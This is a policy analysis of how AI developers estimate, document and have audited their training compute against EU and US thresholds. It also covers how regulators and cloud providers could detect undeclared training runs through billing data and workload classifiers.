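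If this phase took 10 million H100-hours, its average utilisation was about 20%. Applying the 40% from pre-training to those hours would double the compute estimate to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer should therefore estimate each phase separately, using that phase's own utilisation.

### Ranking the available records

A developer should use the best records it has for each phase. The ranking below resembles the one in carbon accounting, where suppliers' own data come first and spending data come last. For the lower rows, the example assumes the developer has lost its better records.

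| Available records | What the developer has to assume | Estimate for the example, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete job logs, with tokens and model size | That the formula covers the model's design | 7.5–8.0 × 10^25 |
| 2. Bills and measured utilisation of 38–42% | That the measurements represent the whole run | 7.0–7.8 × 10^25 |
| 3. Bills only | Utilisation of 20–60% | 3.7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
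| 4. Energy use of 60,000 megawatt-hours | 1–1.4 kilowatts per chip, and utilisation of 20–60% | 3.1 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 5. Spending of $129.6 million | $2–3 per chip-hour, and utilisation of 20–60% | 3.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |

Job logs come first because they give the narrowest range and, unlike bills and utilisation readings, show which hours went into counted training. Heim and colleagues call an estimate from bills "theoretical" and one from hardware readings "empirical", and note that both give only an upper limit for any single training run. The upper end of the job-log range allows for attention adding about 6%, as it did for Llama 3.1.

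Estimates lose the most precision between the second and third rows. Without measured utilisation, the highest estimate is three times the lowest, rather than about a tenth above it. A developer that can recover only one missing record should look for its utilisation logs, even if they cover just a few representative weeks.

Energy use mainly helps to estimate chip-hours. It is a poor guide to utilisation because power doesn't rise in proportion to speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* studies the link between utilisation and power only for training limited by the speed of arithmetic, and says the relationship is unlikely to be simple when memory is the bottleneck. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists predicting a workload's utilisation and power draw among the unsolved research problems.

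Spending gives almost the same range as energy here, but it ranks lower because prices depend on negotiation. The developer in the example paid $2.50 per chip-hour. Someone who knew only the total spent and assumed a price between $2 and $3 would get 43 to 65 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 6.2 to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A real invoice may also include storage, support and reserved chips that nobody used. If the cloud provider is an investor in the developer, the price may be far from the market rate.

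Even so, the spending figure is enough to answer the EU question, because the lowest compute estimate it gives is three times the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Poor records are a problem only if the range of estimates they give includes a threshold.

The developer should record how reliable the estimate is, whatever its source. Epoch AI's database of AI models keeps a confidence rating alongside estimated values, as described in its documentation, *Estimation*. The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer notifying the Commission should give the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain any approximations.

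### When the two formulas disagree

The Commission lets developers use any method as long as they believe the result is within 30% of the figure they report. For an estimate of 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, that allows a true value between 5.2 and 9.6 × 10^25. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, particularly before training has finished. A developer that calculates 1.2 × 10^25 can't report 0.95 × 10^25 on the grounds that the difference is less than 30%.

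A developer that has only bills will struggle to meet this standard. If it assumes 40% utilisation, the true value has to lie between 28% and 52% for the estimate to be accurate enough. Several of the recent measurements are below that range. The developer therefore needs specific evidence for 40%, such as test results from the same software on the same chips.

The two formulas can also differ by more than the margin. Erben and colleagues report that earlier work found that they usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Across 23 estimates for models whose developers had published the necessary details, the typical difference was a factor of 1.4. Most of that work relied on public information, so a developer with its own logs should do better.

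Suppose the hardware-based estimate is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the architecture-based one is 0.7 × 10^25. Each is outside the other's 30% margin, and the EU threshold lies between them. Erben and colleagues propose using the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two estimates divided by their sum. Here it gives 0.93 × 10^25, so the developer would not have to notify. The ordinary average, 1.05 × 10^25, would put the model over the threshold.

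The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower estimate, which is an odd choice for a rule meant to catch powerful models. More importantly, no average can correct a mistake in one of the inputs. If the hardware-based estimate is higher, the bill may include idle chips or experiments, or the developer may have assumed too high a utilisation. If the architecture-based estimate is higher, the developer may have counted inactive parameters or used the 16-bit peak speed for 8-bit training. The developer should first look for the cause of the difference, and average the two estimates only if it can't find one.

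Close agreement can be misleading too. Most developers calculate utilisation from the number of tokens their system processes per second. If T is that number, then

U = (6 × P × T) / (N × H)

Substituting this into the hardware-based formula cancels N and H and leaves C = 6 × P × T × L. Since T × L is the total number of tokens, D, this equals 6 × P × D. The two estimates then agree because they are the same calculation, and a wrong parameter count would affect both equally. To get an independent estimate, the developer needs utilisation from hardware counters, corrected for repeated calculations.

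### When the range includes a threshold

If the developer in the example has only its bills, its estimate ranges from 3.7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes the 10^26 threshold. It could use its best estimate, use the upper end of the range, or look for better data. The table shows the result of each approach for three possible values of the true utilisation.

| True utilisation | True compute, in FLOP | Best estimate (assumes 40%) | Upper bound (assumes 60%) | Measured utilisation |
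|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.6 × 10^25 | Below, correct | Above, wrong | Below, correct |
| 40% | 7.4 × 10^25 | Below, correct | Above, wrong | Below, correct |
| 56% | 1.03 × 10^26 | Below, wrong | Above, correct | Above, correct |

Deciding by the best estimate is the simplest approach, and it avoids placing duties on developers whose models are probably below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines broadly follow this approach for the EU threshold: a developer notifies if its estimate is above 10^25 and otherwise keeps monitoring. But the guidelines also call for notification when a developer can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. An estimate of 0.98 × 10^25 with a 30% margin seems to meet that description.

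Using the best estimate rewards developers for not measuring their utilisation. A developer with a true utilisation of 56% would be better off keeping no logs and assuming 40%, because measuring would show that the law applied to it.

Using the upper bound reverses that incentive, because a developer with poor records gets the least favourable estimate and can improve it by measuring. The drawback is that the rule also applies to some models below the threshold. For a developer that achieves 40%, assuming 60% lowers the effective threshold from 10^26 to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 100% would lower it to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be hard to justify because no large training run comes close to that speed.

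Getting better data usually costs little compared with either mistake. The developer has already spent $129.6 million on chips, and its software very likely recorded tokens per second. If a sample of those logs shows utilisation between 38% and 42%, the highest estimate falls to 7.8 × 10^25, which settles the question.

The most sensible rule combines these approaches. A developer whose whole range is on one side of the threshold doesn't need a more precise estimate. Otherwise it should measure utilisation, and if it can't do so before the deadline, it should use the upper end of its range. For the EU threshold, this means notifying when in doubt. The drawback is that a developer that disputes the classification has to comply while the Commission considers its arguments. But a developer that wrongly fails to notify risks a fine, and the developer is usually the party that could have kept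 better records.

Even with good logs, a developer's estimate may span the threshold, ranging for example from 0.95 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. More precision is then probably not worth the effort, because a model at the top of that range is hardly more dangerous than one at the bottom. The developer should treat the model as covered.

A forecast needs the same treatment, with an allowance for changes of plan. At 40% utilisation, the 40,000 chips in the example perform about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day and pass the EU threshold on the eighth day. The run ends at 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold. But if the developer kept cloud A's 24,000 chips and went on training the same model, it would cross that threshold after another 32 days. The Commission expects developers below the EU threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. The easiest way is to calculate in advance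 how many more chip-hours the model can use, and to check the total whenever the developer extends a lease.

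## Having the figure checked independently

When a developer collects its bills, applies the exclusions and estimates its training compute itself, nobody independent has checked the figure. Companies that publish accounts or emissions figures face the same problem, and they usually address it by paying an outside practitioner to examine the figures and sign a conclusion, a service called assurance. No assurance standard exists specifically for training compute, but most of what an emissions auditor does also applies to it.

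### What an assurance conclusion means

A practitioner can give one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary audit of company accounts, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state that the figure is free of material error. For limited assurance, the practitioner mostly questions staff and tests whether the numbers are plausible, then concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest a material error. To give limited assurance on a compute figure, a practitioner might read the developer's calculation and ask where its 40% utilisation came from. For reasonable assurance, they would get the chip-hours from the cloud provider and measure the utilisation again.

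An error is material if it could change a decision by somebody who relies on the figure. Practitioners often express this threshold as a percentage. In the EU's emissions trading system, companies hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit, and verifiers must give reasonable assurance. The materiality level is 5% of a site's emissions, or 2% for sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year.

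For training compute, it makes sense to set the materiality level at the distance between the declared figure and the threshold, because a 5% error matters only when the figure is close to the threshold. A fixed percentage suits an emissions scheme, where every tonne costs money.

Emissions auditors have worked under ISAE 3410, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, since 2013. Its successor, ISSA 5000, covers all sustainability information and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first use it in their reports on 2027. Training compute is not really sustainability information, so an auditor checking it would more naturally follow ISAE 3000, the board's general standard for assurance on anything other than historical accounts, and borrow the emissions standards' treatment of estimates and supplier data.

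### Whether assurance improves the figures

Company reports provide modest evidence that assurance practitioners find mistakes. *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (Ballou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that companies with assured reports were more likely to correct figures they had published earlier. But companies choose whether to buy assurance, and the ones that do may be more careful anyway.

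A field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat is more useful here, because it concerned a legal limit. Plants there had to have an auditor measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors reported many readings just below the limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%.

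For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants went on to pollute less.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so it's hard to know how much each contributed. A large accounting firm also has more reputation to lose than a small testing laboratory in Gujarat. Still, a developer just above a compute threshold wants the same thing from its auditor as those plants did. A law that let developers choose and pay their own auditors, with nobody repeating any of the work, would risk the same result.

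Assurance is also weakest for Scope 3 emissions, which most resemble rented compute. California's SB 253, as passed in 2023, requires limited assurance for Scopes 1 and 2 at first and reasonable assurance from 2030, but no assurance for Scope 3 before 2030. Google's auditors don't check the carbon reports that its cloud customers use for their Scope 3 figures. An auditor of training compute would have to check this kind of data more thoroughly.

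The EU already has a test of independence that a compute audit could borrow. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with other developers matter too. Google and Amazon develop models, so the test would cover an auditor's ties to them, but not necessarily its ties to a cloud provider that only rents out chips. For a compute audit, the test should cover every company that supplied chip-hours.

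### What a compute auditor would do

Suppose a developer declares 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25. Two cloud providers billed it for a total of 9 million H100 chip-hours. The developer says 6 million went into training the model at 40% utilisation and the other 3 million were exempt experiments and tests.

The auditor first checks the developer's payments for any cloud provider missing from the list, then writes to each provider for a statement of the chips and hours it allocated. The request and the reply should go directly between the auditor and the provider, because the developer could alter a statement that passed through its hands. The auditor should also confirm who is answering. In the 2026 smuggling indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors alleged that a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

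The auditor next reconciles the provider's bills with the developer's job logs. Picking jobs from the log and looking for them on the bill shows that the declared jobs took place, but it can't reveal a job that the developer left out. To find omissions, the auditor has to pick chip-hours from the bill and trace them to the jobs that used them. When a developer is tempted to report too little, this second test matters much more than the first.

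*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter version for a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above some threshold. The developer would verify every workload in its data centres, show that none of them contributed to such a model, and show that their operations add up to the data centres' total capacity. Ideally, it could do this without revealing what the workloads were. An auditor with bills and logs can only do the same sum from those records, but would still need to account for all the chip-hours, including those that the developer says were for something else.

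The auditor then repeats the estimate. The doubtful number is the utilisation. The auditor can test this by having the developer restart training from a saved copy of the unfinished model and run it for an hour on the same kind of cluster while the auditor measures the speed. On 3,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $7,500. Recalculating the developer's spreadsheet is easy but achieves little, because it reuses the developer's utilisation figure.

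If the model has 100 billion parameters, 40% utilisation means that each chip processes about 660 tokens per second. Over 6 million chip-hours, that comes to about 14 trillion tokens and 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP. If the auditor measured 800 tokens per second, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would be over the threshold. This calculation doesn't rely on the developer's token count.

A dishonest developer could slow its software down during the auditor's test. The auditor can make this harder by choosing which saved copy of the model and which version of the code to run, and by comparing the measured speed with the average speed of the real run. That average is the number of tokens processed between two saved copies divided by the time between them. If the developer kept the copies in the cloud provider's storage, the provider's records should show when each one arrived.

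The last step is to check whether the 3 million excluded hours were rightly excluded. One way is for the auditor to trace the released model back through its saved copies to the start of training. Every job in that chain must be included in the count, along with the jobs that generated the model's private training data. The auditor then samples the excluded jobs and checks that nothing from them went into the model.

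The auditor may not need to check all the hours this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that, when checking a rule about developing models, a verifier that can establish how much computation went into development need not confirm what the remaining chips were doing. One way to establish that is to lock some chips into small fixed groups that are impractical for training. If a developer answers its users' questions on such chips, the auditor can set those hours aside and concentrate on the clusters that could have trained a large model.

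### How the distance from the threshold decides the work

The number of chip-hours an auditor needs to sample depends on how many would have to be mislabelled for the model to cross the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the developer in the example is about 1.05 million chip-hours short of 10^25 FLOP, which is 35% of the 3 million it excluded. The auditor can pick excluded chip-hours at random and examine the jobs that used them. If 35% were mislabelled, the chance that seven picks would all be properly exempt is 0.65 to the power of seven, or about 5%. Seven clean results therefore give 95% confidence that mislabelled hours don't put the model above the threshold.

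The table repeats the calculation for other declared figures, with the same 3 million excluded hours. The second column shows the utilisation at which the counted hours alone would reach the threshold.

| Declared compute, in FLOP | Utilisation that would reach 10^25 (declared: 40%) | Share of excluded hours that would have to be mislabelled | Clean samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
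| 0.50 × 10^25 | 80% | More than 100% | None |
| 0.85 × 10^25 | 47% | 35% | 7 |
| 0.95 × 10^25 | 42% | 12% | 25 |
| 0.99 × 10^25 | 40.4% | 2.3% | 127 |

In the first row, the auditor only has to confirm the chip-hours and be satisfied that utilisation was below 80%. Large training runs are unlikely to reach that level, so limited assurance is enough. In the last row, the auditor would have to examine 127 jobs or parts of jobs and measure utilisation to within half a percentage point, which may be impossible. That developer would spend less by accepting that the model is covered.

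These sample sizes are minimums because they treat each kind of error separately, while a real figure could be slightly wrong in both ways at once. They also assume that an auditor will recognise a mislabelled job when they see it. Many people who can audit accounts could not tell a training job from an experiment by reading its code. The team therefore needs somebody who has trained large models, and most of those people work for developers.

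A developer that declares a figure above the 10^25 threshold hardly needs an audit for classification, since it has already accepted the duties. It may still need one for the American threshold of 10^26. The audits worth paying for are those of developers that declare a figure below 10^25 but within a factor of two or three of it.

If the developer notifies the Commission before the training run, an auditor can confirm only the booked chips at that stage. The auditor can't reach a conclusion on the total training compute until training ends.

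### Reusing auditors' reports on cloud providers

Cloud providers already pay auditors to examine their internal controls, because thousands of customers would otherwise ask to do it themselves. The resulting System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports follow standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts, and a SOC 2 report covers matters such as security, availability and whether systems process data correctly. A type 1 report describes the controls on a particular date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

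If a type 2 report covers the systems that meter machine time and produce bills, a compute auditor can rely on the provider's statement without testing the meters again for every developer. A report that covers who can alter usage records also helps address the concern that a provider might change them as a favor to a customer.

Before relying on a SOC report, the auditor has to check its scope, because a report on data centre security may not cover metering. The period has to include the training run, so a report for the year to September is no evidence about a run in November. SOC reports cover tests of controls, so they don't give a customer's chip-hours or the utilisation that the customer's software achieved. A provider's report also can't cover the customer's side, such as whether the developer listed all of its accounts. At best, a SOC report replaces part of the work on the provider's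 statement. The auditor still has to do the reconciliation, the new estimate and the tests of exclusions.

### What a regulator can check from its desk

Audits are expensive, but the AI Office can do some useful checks using only the documents that developers already have to keep. Erben and colleagues propose that it calculate chip-hours from the energy used to get a third estimate, which it can compare with the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based ones. They would treat it as evidence of non-compliance if the estimates differed by more than a factor of ten or didn't fit the other information about the training. The office could also ask for the inputs to each formula.

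The factor of ten is generous. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is hard to blame on fraud. But a developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could give a correct hardware-based estimate, falsify its number of tokens to bring the architecture-based estimate down to 0.9 × 10^25, and still show a gap of less than sixfold. A regulator should ask for an explanation of a gap that size, and probably of any gap above a factor of two, but should treat the gap alone as evidence against the developer only when it reaches a factor of ten.

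The energy check is weaker than it looks when the developer rents its chips, because the developer will often have estimated its energy use from its chip-hours. If the AI Office converts the energy back into chip-hours, it will get the developer's own number again. The check has some value only if the energy figure comes from the cloud provider or the site's electricity bills. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies' environmental reports could supply the data, but these usually cover whole companies and would have to be much more detailed to be useful for checking one model.

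As Erben and colleagues acknowledge, comparing a developer's own figures with each other can't expose fraud if the developer falsifies them consistently. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

The regulator can make it harder for the developer to report false figures that agree with each other by getting some of the inputs elsewhere. It can get the chip-hours from the cloud provider, and it can get the number of parameters from the model itself if the AI Office uses its power to request access to the weights (the file of parameter values). The developer could still understate its utilisation and its number of tokens together. To detect that, somebody has to measure the speed of the training software, which a regulator can't do in a desk review.

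Erben and colleagues' second method is to get the data from cloud providers. The regulator would want to know what kind of work a customer was doing and how much. A provider can see from its billing data whether a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for months, and such a customer was very probably training a large model. Erben and colleagues consider this method technically feasible, because providers already collect much of what is needed, but legally difficult. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments, above all the United States.

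They therefore suggest a voluntary version. The regulator would encourage developers to ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance, but the providers could refuse. This is a modest proposal, but developers can write such a request into their contracts, and a regulator can reasonably be more suspicious of a figure submitted without a statement from the provider.

### Compute provisioning audits

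Avellar and Grunewald propose a check that starts from the cloud provider instead. They designed it for American export controls, in case the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, one day limits how much computation foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers as a condition of buying American chips. The audit would have four steps:

1. The cloud provider compiles its allocation logs and billing or usage records for each customer, with readings of utilisation or power draw if it has them.
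2. It makes a hardware-based estimate of each customer's operations. Without a measurement of utilisation, it assumes a default value or infers one from power draw.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports the totals to BIS or to accredited auditors, with the supporting records.

The provider performs all four steps, so the audit is mostly a supervised self-report. Avellar and Grunewald leave the checking to BIS or to the auditors, but the United States doesn't yet have a system for accrediting such auditors. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the burden by applying the procedure only to customers that exceed some number of chip-hours per quarter and are in places with a high risk of forbidden uses.

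They rate the method "novel", because nobody uses it yet, and "medium" for effectiveness, which means it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. For access they rate it "relatively invasive", a grade for methods that need limited or remote access to a company's systems. They rate physical inspections of data centres as highly effective but "invasive". They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. The "medium" rating seems fair, mainly because a customer can spread its work over several providers.

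The method would need some changes to work for a compute threshold. It adds up all of a customer's computation, while the legal threshold applies to a single model. If the cloud providers in the earlier example assumed 40% utilisation for all 9 million chip-hours, their reports would add up to 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP and put the developer over the EU threshold, although its model may have used only 0.85 × 10^25. Half-yearly reporting can also split a training run between two reports. The audits would therefore help a regulator choose which developers to examine, but would be a poor way to classify their models. If the default utilisation was high enough, the regulator could skip every customer whose total was below the threshold and ask the rest to document their exclusions.

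### Whether the AI Office can question a cloud provider

Article 91 of the AI Act gives the AI Office its main power to obtain information, and that power applies to the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the Commission may request the documentation a developer must keep and any additional information needed to assess whether the developer complies. The article doesn't mention the developer's suppliers.

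The second half of that power is broad and should cover the developer's cloud contracts, bills and job logs, and any statement that a cloud provider has given the developer. The Commission has to state in its request the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which the Future of Life Institute puts at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers also have a general duty to cooperate with the Commission. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer obtain a document that it doesn't have and its cloud provider refuses to write.

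Several cloud providers are also developers, but this helps only a little because, as the article is worded, the Commission can address a request only to the developer "of the general-purpose AI model concerned". It could therefore ask Google how much computation went into Gemini, but it would have to ask Anthropic, not Google, how many TPU hours Anthropic used.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, this may involve access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. This is the most promising route to an independent check, since an expert with an employee's access could read the job logs on the system that stores them. But the infrastructure that hosts the model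 may be a different cluster from the one that trained it. The developer also still has to provide the access, and the European Commission can't use this power to enter a cloud provider's data centre.

In 2026 the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office powers much closer to an inspector's. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order a company to keep its data. An order to keep data would be especially useful for verifying training compute, because some usage logs disappear after 90 days.

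These powers cover certain AI systems, meaning products built on models, but not the training of those models. They also apply to "operators", a term that covers developers, manufacturers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and those who use a system professionally. A company that only rents out chips is not an operator. So the EU can now send inspectors to a firm that deploys a chatbot, but it has to request the records of the chatbot's training compute from the developer in writing.

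### What the AI Office has asked so far

Mätzler reports that the first formal requests of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information". Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The Commission didn't name the companies.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Other questions concerned copyright and the summaries of training data that many developers had not published properly.

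Neither her account nor the other published descriptions mention training compute. The Commission may still have asked about it in the letters, since it can request any of the documentation, which includes the number of operations. Mätzler writes that the office expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which they can hardly do without a compute figure. But the more detailed questions went to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that estimated its model's training compute at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would not normally be in that group, even though its figure is the one most worth checking.

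Euractiv reports that a developer that ignores a request risks a second one and then a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November, but these concerned safety incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and give compute use as one of two examples.

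With 36 people in the responsible unit, the EU is unlikely to build that capacity by auditing every developer itself. It could start with developers that declare between about a third of the threshold and the full threshold. Under Article 91, it could ask each of them for its bills, its list of excluded jobs and any statements from its cloud providers. For the few whose figures remained doubtful, the AI Office could appoint and pay an expert itself, which would avoid the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

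## Finding training runs that were never declared

Auditing declared figures can't reveal a developer that never declared anything. A thorough audit might expose an undeclared model at the audited company, because the auditor traces all of the company's chip-hours to jobs. But clean audits of some developers are no evidence that others have declared their training runs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits the search for undeclared computation into accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure nobody has hidden ones. A cloud provider can help with the known data centres because it knows who its large customers are, whether or not they have declared anything. It doesn't know which of them have notified a regulator, so somebody has to compare its list of large customers with the regulator's list of declared models.

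### Narrowing down the customers

Heim and colleagues propose that a cloud provider first list which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It can then ignore nearly everything else. The list should be short because providers tend to specialise in a few types of machine.

The size of cluster to look for depends on the threshold. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, about 3,250 H100s reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A screening rule should assume a more efficient developer, because a customer it misses is not checked again. At 60% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, about 1,100 H100s would reach the threshold in the same time. The provider would therefore list every configuration with at least 1,100 H100s on a fast network.

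Next, it looks for customers who keep such a cluster long enough to reach 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 2.3 million chip-hours on the same assumptions. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. A warning at half the threshold would let the provider ask questions while the run was still going.

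Recording only total compute can miss a customer who uses several providers one after another. Somebody who rents 3,000 chips from one provider for 30 days uses 2.16 million chip-hours, just under the limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to also record the computing speed available to a customer, which would show that this customer was on course to pass the limit two days later.

The provider then asks each flagged customer what the cluster is for. This takes little effort and will settle most cases, since a company that serves a chatbot to millions of people can easily explain what its chips are for. A customer can lie, but a regulator may later use the false written statement against it. To check the answers, the provider has to work out from technical signals what the chips are doing, which is called workload classification.

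### Recognising training from the outside

Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to have recognisable features. Thousands of chips work at a fairly constant speed for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns, and send little to the internet.

Network records can also show how big a job is. A provider knows which machines a customer rents but not how many jobs run on them. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a way to separate the jobs using about a minute of network traffic. Chips exchange data only with others in the same training job, so the provider can link every pair that communicates, and each linked group is one job. This could distinguish a single run on 3,000 chips from thirty runs on 100 chips each. The grouping is weaker evidence of what a job is for, because a large model answering users' questions may also run on several machines.

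The best-known accuracy figure for workload classification, just over 95%, is less relevant than it sounds. It comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which reports results for classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples) trained on MIT Supercloud readings such as power, temperature and memory use. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which came from 3,430 jobs that researchers ran and labelled on a cluster with 448 V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The jobs covered ten neural network designs, mostly for images.

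But every labelled job was AI training, and the classifiers had to identify which network each job was training. The test therefore doesn't measure how well they distinguish training from other work, although Ansari cites the result as accuracy in identifying AI training. The figure may also be too high. Weiss and colleagues split 19,481 chip recordings at random into training and test sets, so recordings from one job could end up in both.

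In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could distinguish training from other work, using nine readings that chips already provide once a second. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work on nine types of Nvidia chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when training was disguised using methods designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

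These results assume that nobody tampers with the readings. This assumption is more plausible for rented chips than for chips a company owns, because the cloud provider usually controls the software that collects the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid the problem by measuring current with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of measurements, on models it hadn't seen. Disguising the training made it 28% to 69% slower.

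*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a chip's activity with a recording of its declared work and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of training. In the test, the monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the declared work, the monitor can then treat training as declared work, with no sign that it has failed.

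One false alarm every 8.8 hours is impressive for one chip, but the same rate across 3,250 chips would produce nearly 9,000 a day. A provider would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. This may work well, since a large training run should set off thousands of alarms together, but Kimpson tested only one H200 running a small model. Gargiulo and Kulp also used one H200, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time.

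The best evidence that training can be detected from a whole data centre's power use comes from a simulation. Chips in a large training run compute together at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a method from sonar to follow this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. Runs using the most effective disguise escaped detection over a full day of monitoring in 13% of cases, but in a small training test, training with that disguise took 93% more computation to get the same result.

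The power data came from a mathematical model, and the researchers had no measurements to check its inference part against. Even if the method works in a real building, a meter on the whole building can't show which customer is training, and it will also pick up runs below the compute threshold, which nobody has to declare.

### What a 5% error rate means

Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The main reason is that so few customers train frontier models.

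Suppose a cloud provider has 1,000 customers who use AI chips, and five of them are training models above the threshold. Four have declared their runs and one hasn't. The classifier misses 5% of runs above the threshold and wrongly flags 5% of the other customers.

| Customers the classifier checks | Training above the threshold | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
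| All 1,000 | 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |
| The 40 with enough chip-hours | 5 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 73% |
| The 36 of those who haven't declared a run | 1 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 35% |

If the provider checked everybody, ten out of eleven flags would be wrong. A better classifier would help only a little. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the share of correct flags in the first row would rise from 9% to 14%. If the provider counted chip-hours first, using billing data it already has, the share would rise to 73%.

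The last row is the relevant one for undeclared runs. The provider would have to follow up with about three flagged customers for each violation it finds. That ratio is manageable if following up means a phone call and a request for documents, but it would be unacceptable if every flag automatically went to a regulator or cut off the customer's chips.

The table makes the classifier look better than it is because it counts the other 35 customers as not training anything. Many of them are probably training smaller models. A perfect classifier would flag those customers too, so the provider also needs to know the size of each job.

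Repeating the test doesn't necessarily fix the errors. Rahman and Tajdari classified recordings of about 30 seconds, and a provider could collect thousands of those a day from each chip. Averaging the results would remove nearly all the errors if they were random, but if a customer's inference service looks like training, the classifier will flag it every time.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify as training or inference because it mixes generating answers with training on them. When a model generates 4 trillion tokens and trains on 1 trillion of them, generation takes 57% of the operations. If separate chips do the generating, a classifier applied to one chip at a time could reasonably label most of the work as inference, although all of it counts toward training compute under the EU's rules.

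The published tests offer little reassurance that undeclared training would be found. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognise when the software updates the model's parameters, a step that never happens on chips that only generate answers. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* works only when the chips train synchronously, so it would miss some forms of reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that large batches of inference can produce a rhythm like that of training.

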